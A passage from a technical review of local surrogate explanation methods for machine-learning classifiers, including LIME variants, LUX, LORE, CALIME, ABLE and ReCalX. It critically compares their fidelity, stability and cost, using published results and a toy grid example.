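Recent papers still report higher fidelity on generated samples as evidence of better explanations. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replaced LIME's linear formula with one made of several straight pieces. Across five data sets, three types of black box and six bandwidths, the new method's root mean squared error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, a LIME variant that keeps the linear formula but draws its samples directly from the intended neighbourhood.

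They calculated these errors on 50,000 artificial samples from the same sampler that LEMON and the new method use for fitting. LIME learns from different samples. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's even though both fit linear formulas, so fitting and testing on the same distribution may explain much of the new method's advantage over LIME. The comparison with LEMON is fairer and suggests that the new method's more flexible formula approximates the black box better on those samples.

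The surrogates have not been tested on real records. At the largest bandwidth in the wine experiment, the sampler gives each of 13 measurements a standard deviation of about 4. If the measurements are in standardised units, only about 1 in 2,600 artificial wines has all 13 within three units of the target's values. At the smallest bandwidth, 0.1, the samples are so close to the target that the neighbourhood probably contains none of the other 177 real wines.

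The error measure can also hide an empty surrogate, because it doesn't compare the surrogate with a constant. For one black box trained on breast cancer data, both LEMON and the new method had an error of only 0.001 at LIME's default bandwidth. A linear formula can match a probability that closely over such a wide region only if the probability hardly changes there, so a constant would probably have done almost as well. R² or Target-Model Skill would have revealed this.

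Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use R², again on artificial samples. For a neural network that predicts house prices in California, the linear surrogate scored 0.297, an ordinary tree 0.890 and their own, smoother tree 0.960. They fit the surrogates with more weight on nearby samples, but their formula for R² weights every sample equally. Distant samples can therefore dominate the score, as they did in Burger's experiment.

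The California data include latitude and longitude. If the sampler changes the two separately, some of the artificial homes will be in the Pacific Ocean. The network predicts a price for them anyway, and a flexible tree raises its R² by reproducing those prices. The published scores don't show how much of the improvement from 0.297 to 0.960 comes from these homes.

The same test may be unfair to methods that avoid artificial samples. DLIME, which fits its surrogate only to real training records, had the lowest fidelity of 11 methods on the California data (0.260) and also came last on the breast cancer and diabetes data. By the paper's definition, fidelity is measured on artificial samples, which DLIME never used for fitting, so these scores don't show how well DLIME describes the network's predictions for real records.

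Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compared the explanations of neighbouring real records, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On the California data, their tree had the highest fidelity of the three surrogates but the lowest similarity, at 0.794, compared with 0.834 for the linear surrogate and 0.864 for the ordinary tree. Their tree had the highest similarity on four of the eight data sets. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault, since the network may treat neighbouring homes differently. Scoring each surrogate on the held-out homes nearest to its target would test this directly, and the 20,640 California records are enough to keep those neighbourhoods from being too small.

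## Which changes to the sampling help, and at what cost?

s-LIME moves its samples closer to the target, which can stop a linear surrogate from collapsing but doesn't keep the samples near real records. Other repairs fit the surrogate to real records, generate samples that follow the distribution of the data, or sample around the black box's decision boundary. Researchers have also tried more flexible surrogates and corrections to the black box's probabilities.

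### Fitting the tree to real records

The most direct way to avoid phantom branches is to fit the tree to records that exist. Burger's local resampling did this for linear surrogates. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* does it for trees, in five steps:

1. LUX selects the records nearest to the target, with an equal number from each class that the black box predicts. A refused applicant surrounded by other refusals therefore still gets some grants in the neighbourhood. By default, there is no limit on how far away those grants can be.
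2. It looks back from the selected records across the boundary and adds their nearest neighbours that share the target's prediction. These records help to fill the gap between the target and the boundary.
3. It divides the whole training table into dense clusters with OPTICS, a standard clustering algorithm, and adds every cluster that overlaps the neighbourhood.
4. It generates a limited number of extra samples around uncertain records, where the black box's confidence is more than one standard deviation below its average.
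5. It fits a decision tree that favours features with large SHAP values.

In step 5, LUX multiplies the usual gain of each split by the average absolute SHAP value of the feature:

LUX gain = gain × importance

It also fits a straight, slanted boundary to the two most important features and uses it if its LUX gain is higher.

Suppose LUX explains the target (5,5) on the 6×6 grid and starts with two records per class. Step 1 selects the records at (5,5) and (3,3), and step 2 adds those at (4,4). The splits x1 ≥ 4 and x2 ≥ 4 are equally good on these records, so LUX picks the one whose feature has the higher importance. The mean absolute interventional Shapley values over all 12 records are 0.417 for x1 and 0.083 for x2. LUX would therefore choose x1 ≥ 4 and need no further split.

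This result still depends on artificial inputs such as (5,1), because the observational version would give both features the same importance. The weighting can also lead to a worse split. With the values above, any split on x1 would be chosen over a perfect split on x2 if it gained more than a fifth as much.

The extra samples in step 4 can also fall outside the data. To choose a direction, LUX fits a straight line to each feature's SHAP values and moves copies of records down the slope. On the grid, the slope for x1 is 3.5 times as steep as the slope for x2. A copy of (4,4) that moved one unit in x1 would move only about 0.3 units in x2 and leave the diagonal.

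In version 2 of the paper, Bobek and Nalepa wrote that LUX generates no data. In version 3, they write that it limits data generation, although they still state in their summary that LUX does not depend on synthetic samples. LUX evidently generates little data, since almost none of its branches were phantom in their tests.

LUX's counterfactuals are also more realistic, because each one is the nearest case in a branch with a different prediction. For (5,5), LUX would suggest the real record (3,3), whereas LORE would change one feature and suggest (3,5) or (5,1). Reaching (3,3) means changing both features, so the more realistic advice can be harder to follow.

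### How much better are LUX's explanations?

Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE, EXPLAN and Anchor on 57 real data sets and explained about 10% of the test cases in each. The table shows the mean rank for fidelity, where 4 is best, and the average F1 score on five of the data sets.

| | LUX | LORE | EXPLAN | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank for fidelity | 3.40 | 2.54 | 2.47 | 1.58 |
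| F1, California house prices | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| F1, diabetes | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| F1, liver patients | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| F1, textures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| F1, software defects (pc1) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Mean ranks show how often a method wins but not by how much. On 56 of the data sets, LUX scored higher than LORE 39 times and lower 10 times, but its average lead was only 0.024. It led EXPLAN by about 0.03 and Anchor by about 0.14. The gap to Anchor was larger partly because any case that a method failed to explain was supposed to count as 0.

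Some of the published scores don't look like measurements. LORE and EXPLAN both have an F1 score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.00 on the software-defect data sets kc1, pc1, pc3 and pc4, and EXPLAN also has it on the shuttle data set. Measured F1 scores are unlikely to be identical for every explained case in several data sets. On the four software-defect data sets, both methods also have constant scores for other measures, such as 0.20 and 0.22 for agreement with SHAP. The constants are probably placeholders for failed runs, which would contradict the rule that failures count as 0. Without the affected data sets, LUX's average lead falls to 0.020 over LORE and 0.022 over EXPLAN.

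LUX has a clearer advantage in simplicity and in the fidelity of the parts of the tree that supply counterfactuals. Its mean rank for simplicity was 3.53, compared with 2.84 for Anchor, which came second. Bobek and Nalepa also calculated the F1 score of each whole tree to estimate how faithful its counterfactuals would be. On data from a wall-following robot, LUX scored 0.91, LORE 0.68 and EXPLAN 0.64. LUX also ranked first for agreement with SHAP, but this result means little because LUX chooses its splits partly by using SHAP values.

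Bobek and Nalepa name computation as a major drawback of LUX, because every explanation requires SHAP values, a neighbour search and density clustering, which take a lot of time and memory on large tables. LUX also needs a meaningful distance between records, which is harder to define when there are many features or when the inputs are images or text.

The neighbourhood can also become wide. If the nearest granted application is very different from the clerk's, step 1 includes it anyway, and step 3 may add the whole cluster around it, so LUX can have the problem of distant clusters too. A stricter setting limits step 1 to the distance of the nearest record from another class, but then the neighbourhood may contain few records. Someone without access to the data can't use LUX.

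### Generating samples that follow the data

A generator can produce more samples than there are records, and is designed to preserve the correlations in those records. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, AutoLIME, also known as ALIME. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. AutoLIME changes the compressed numbers, and the network turns the results into complete records.

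An autoencoder that compresses the grid's records to one number could keep its samples on the diagonal. With two numbers, it could copy every input, and changing those numbers separately would again produce points such as (5,1). The method therefore depends on how strongly the autoencoder compresses the data. MeLIME also adapts its samples to the data, but Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that it requires domain knowledge to set up.

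CALIME, the causal method of Cinquini and Guidotti, first infers from a reference table which features influence which others. It then generates samples that follow these relationships. For instance, if a change in age normally changes years of employment, the generator should adjust years of employment when it changes age.

Khadka and colleagues tested CALIME on 18 neural networks trained on six data sets. Its average R² was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for LIME, but it scored below LIME for all three networks trained on the Adult census data. These scores are hard to compare because each method was tested on samples from its own neighbourhoods. CALIME's explanations were much less stable than LIME's. When the target changed slightly, the Jaccard overlap between the old and new sets of five most important features was 0.44 for CALIME and 0.88 for LIME. Each CALIME explanation took 52 to 65 seconds,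 compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

### Letting experts define the neighbourhood

An expert can also supply rules for which samples are realistic. In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) replaced LORE's sampler with ones that follow such rules. In one case, a random forest predicted the level of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces from infections and mobility in the preceding weeks. The new sampler avoided sudden jumps between levels by using transition probabilities estimated from the data. In the other, a random forest classified the movements of fishing vessels, and the sampler kept the speed statistics in order, so a vessel's minimum speed could never exceed its median.

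They also asked language models to write samplers from descriptions of the rules. The table shows the size of the surrogate tree for one example from each case.

| Source of the neighbourhood | Leaves, vessels | Leaves, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random changes | 153 | 136 |
| Nearest training records | 59 | 60 |
| LORE's genetic search | 39 | 36 |
| Genetic search with expert rules | 6 | 3 |
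| Sampler written by a language model | 5 | 5 |
| Sampler with expert rules | 3 | 2 |

The trees fitted to real records were fairly large, so using real records doesn't guarantee a simple explanation. Cappuccio and colleagues attribute the trees' size to neighbourhoods that extended too far from the target.

The small trees are harder to interpret because a tree may have two leaves either when the boundary is simple or when the sampler hardly varied the inputs, and the comparison includes no fidelity scores to distinguish the two. The COVID-19 results also contradict each other. The printed rule from the sampler with expert rules has eight conditions, but a tree with two leaves can only produce a rule with one. The printed rule from real records has five conditions.

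Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that, contrary to their expectations, better samples did not produce better explanations. They found the explanations inadequate even with expert rules, because a tree is built to separate the classes with the fewest conditions and may leave out relationships that matter to an expert. They call domain knowledge "a necessary but insufficient condition" for explanations that match human reasoning.

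It is also unclear how much more realistic the samples were. In the COVID-19 case, the samples made by independent random changes were the closest of all the artificial samples to the training data, with a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.005 compared with 0.020 for the expert rules. But this comparison used the whole training table, and a local neighbourhood should differ from it. For the vessels, the expert rules did worse than random changes on maximum mean discrepancy but much better on another measure of the difference between distributions.

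A wrong generator can cause either of the failures it was meant to prevent. If it is too permissive, it creates inputs like (5,1), and phantom branches can return. A generator that is too restrictive may produce samples that all get the same prediction, which leaves the explanation empty. It can also leave out real inputs. For example, one language model wrote a sampler that never combines high speed with a strongly curved path. If some vessels do move that way, the surrogate won't show how the black box classifies them, and a fidelity score on samples from the same generator wouldn't reveal the omission.

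The samplers differ greatly in speed. For the vessels, the sampler with expert rules took about 6.5 seconds per neighbourhood, its genetic version took 53 seconds, and the sampler written by a language model took 0.05 seconds. These times exclude the work of writing and checking the rules. Cappuccio and colleagues found that the language models' code needed validation and debugging, which domain experts may not be able to do.

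### Sampling at the decision boundary

If all the samples near the target get the same prediction, moving the centre of the neighbourhood may help more than changing its size. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that searches larger and larger spheres around the target until it finds an input with a different prediction. It then draws samples evenly from a sphere around that input and fits the surrogate to them.

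This change fixes the empty explanation of a forest. Samples near the clerk's income of 800 all got the same output, but samples around 900 fall on both sides of the nearest step. The explanation then describes a boundary some distance from the clerk, which is useful for a counterfactual but gives little information about how the output varies at 800.

Laugel and colleagues compared their method with LIME on five data sets, using random forests as the black boxes. They tested the surrogates in small spheres around the targets and measured the AUC, the probability that a surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. On credit data, their method averaged 0.85 and LIME 0.67. Tuning LIME's bandwidth for the data set raised its score only to 0.70. On tennis data, their method scored 0.98, LIME 0.85 and the tuned version 0.83. On both data sets, changing where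 the samples were drawn helped more than tuning the bandwidth.

The spheres used for fitting and for testing are both chosen without regard to the positions of real records. On the grid, for example, suppose the method finds the nearest point to the target with a different prediction, then samples that point and those one step away. For the target (5,5), the centre is (3,5), and the tree learns the correct split x1 ≥ 4 even though none of its five samples matches a real record. The targets (3,3), (4,4) and (6,6) get the same split.

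For (1,1) and (2,2), the nearest point with a different prediction is (4,2). The model predicts 0 for the sample (4,1), which is one step from (4,2), so the tree again needs the split x2 ≥ 2. Boundary sampling fills the explanations that were empty at radius 1, but part of their content comes from a region with no records.

Khadka and colleagues use adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. Their method, ABLE, creates 150 points close to the target. From each point, one attack crosses the boundary and a second crosses back. This produces a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all 150 pairs.

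The table compares three versions of ABLE with LIME and GLIME across the 18 networks. Stability is the Jaccard index between the sets of the five most important features before and after a slight change to the target.

| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, several gradient steps | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, one gradient step | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1–0.5 |
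| ABLE, outputs only | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |

ABLE is only slightly more stable than GLIME, and the version of ABLE that uses only outputs is no more stable. The large difference in fidelity scores doesn't show which method is more faithful on the same inputs, because Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on points within 0.2 of the target and each of the other methods on its own kind of neighbourhood. A distance of 0.2 is small. The features were standardised, so if the 14 features of the Adult data were independent, two random people would typically be about five units apart. A linear surrogate can fit the model much more easily within 0.2 of the target than across the wide area that LIME samples.

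The comparison also does not establish whether the adversarial pairs resemble real records. An attack seeks the smallest change that alters the prediction, and ABLE does not require the result to stay near the data. In these experiments, categories such as jobs were coded as numbers, so an attack could produce a value between two jobs.

Most versions of ABLE also need more access than a black-box explainer usually has, because they use the network's gradients. Khadka and colleagues report 300 queries for the fastest version, compared with about 5,000 for LIME. The 300 equals the number of points used to fit the surrogate, so it appears to leave out the gradient calculations and any failed attempts to cross the boundary.

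### More flexible surrogates

A poor fit can also come from a surrogate that is too simple. Shrestha and colleagues build their more flexible formula from hinge functions. A hinge function (x − t)₊ is zero up to a threshold t and then rises in a straight line. A sum of several hinge functions can bend where the black box bends. This formula did not always beat a linear one fitted to the same kind of samples. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default bandwidth, its error was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for the linear formula.

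Extra flexibility can make a surrogate worse for real records, even if its score on artificial samples improves. On the grid, the best surrogate that uses only x1 predicts 0 below x1 = 4 and 0.83 from there on. A more flexible surrogate can add a separate effect for x2, which hinge functions can represent exactly on whole numbers. The least-squares fits to all 36 points have these scores:

| Surrogate | R² on the 36 grid points | R² on the 12 real records |
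|---|---|---|
| Effect of x1 only | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Separate effects of x1 and x2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The second surrogate fits the artificial samples better because it partly captures the black box's behaviour at x2 = 1. It does this by lowering its prediction for every point with x2 = 1, including the real records at (1,1), where it predicts −0.42 instead of 0. With an interaction between x1 and x2, the surrogate would fit all the points perfectly, but it would contain the same unnecessary condition as the tree with the phantom leaf.

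Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree, which starts as an ordinary tree and replaces each sharp split with a gradual transition. If u is the difference between a feature's value and the threshold, an ordinary tree uses only the sign of u, while the neural tree uses tanh(γu). A larger γ makes the transition sharper. The program then adjusts the thresholds and predictions to match the black box more closely.

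With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, and features scaled from 0 to 1, tanh(γu) stays within ±0.76. No input therefore falls completely on one side of a gradual split, and every input contributes to several leaves. A reader can still get a rule from the tree's main path, but that rule no longer fully determines the prediction. Counting the real records in each leaf is also less informative, because a phantom region can affect predictions for real records elsewhere.

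Repeated explanations of the same case varied more with neural trees than with linear surrogates. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between explanations was 0.816 for the neural tree and 0.980 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute some of the variation to the tree's greater expressive power. More flexible surrogates were not always more faithful. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.865, the neural tree 0.713 and the ordinary tree 0.506.

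### Recalibrating the black box

The black box's probabilities can also be unreliable for the altered inputs that explainers use. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that calibration on tabular data generally got worse as they replaced more features with their averages.

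Their method, ReCalX, divides the raw scores behind the black box's probabilities by a number T, called the temperature. It uses a different temperature for each level of perturbation, measured by the share of features replaced. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 3 lowers a probability of 99% to about 82%. To find the temperatures, ReCalX alters records with known outcomes and chooses the values of T for which the adjusted probabilities best predict those outcomes.

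For one neural network trained on credit data, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error across perturbation levels from 0.476 to 0.053. Ordinary recalibration, which uses one temperature fitted to unaltered records, raised the same error from 0.476 to 0.596. Across eight combinations of network and data set, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7% to 92%. Decker and colleagues used only 200 labelled records for each data set, and the correction adds milliseconds to an explanation.

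The benefit for individual explanations is less certain. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between an explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 · ln(1/δ))

At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for them at that confidence level, even if the calibration error is zero.

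On electricity data, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that the explanations ranked highest and retrained the network. Its loss rose by 33% when the recalibrated ranking chose the features and by 24% when the original ranking did. Because they retrained the network, this test shows which features help to predict the outcome, but the original network may have relied on others. Recalibration also made LIME's explanations of images less sensitive to small changes in the picture.

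ReCalX can't remove a phantom branch from LORE or EXPLAN. It doesn't change the order of the classes, so every artificial sample keeps its predicted label, and a tree fitted to those labels stays the same. A linear surrogate fitted to probabilities can change, but it then describes the black box together with the correction. An auditor who wants to know what the bank's model outputs at (5,1) needs the original probability.

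When ReCalX replaces x2 in the record (5,5) with its average, it keeps the original record's outcome. The recalibrated probability is therefore a prediction for an applicant whose x2 is hidden, and it doesn't indicate whether an applicant who really had the altered values would repay a loan.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples closer to the target (s-LIME) | Collapse caused by tiny weights | Works for smooth black boxes but not for forests | The user has to choose a bandwidth, and samples may be unrealistic |
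| Real records (LUX) | Phantom branches, long rules and one-sided neighbourhoods | Almost no phantom branches, simpler rules, and F1 only slightly above LORE's and EXPLAN's | Access to data, heavy computation, a suitable distance measure and sometimes a wide neighbourhood |
| Samples that follow the data (ALIME, MeLIME, CALIME) | Unrealistic samples, and through them phantom branches | CALIME had higher average R² than LIME but much lower stability | Access to data, and errors in the generator that are hard to notice |
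| Neighbourhoods defined by experts | Unrealistic samples and large trees | Much smaller trees in two examples, but explanations that experts would still find inadequate | Expert time, programming and the risk of excluding real cases |
| Samples at the boundary (Laugel and colleagues, ABLE) | Empty explanations from one-sided neighbourhoods | Higher fidelity, measured on artificial samples | Samples may lie off the data, and most versions of ABLE need gradients |
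| More flexible surrogates | Boundaries too complicated for a simple surrogate | Usually lower error on artificial samples | Harder to read, sometimes less stable, and able to copy behaviour where no data lie |
| Recalibration (ReCalX) | Unreliable probabilities for altered inputs | Lower calibration error and better rankings of features for prediction | Labelled records and access to raw scores, with no effect on trees fitted to labels |
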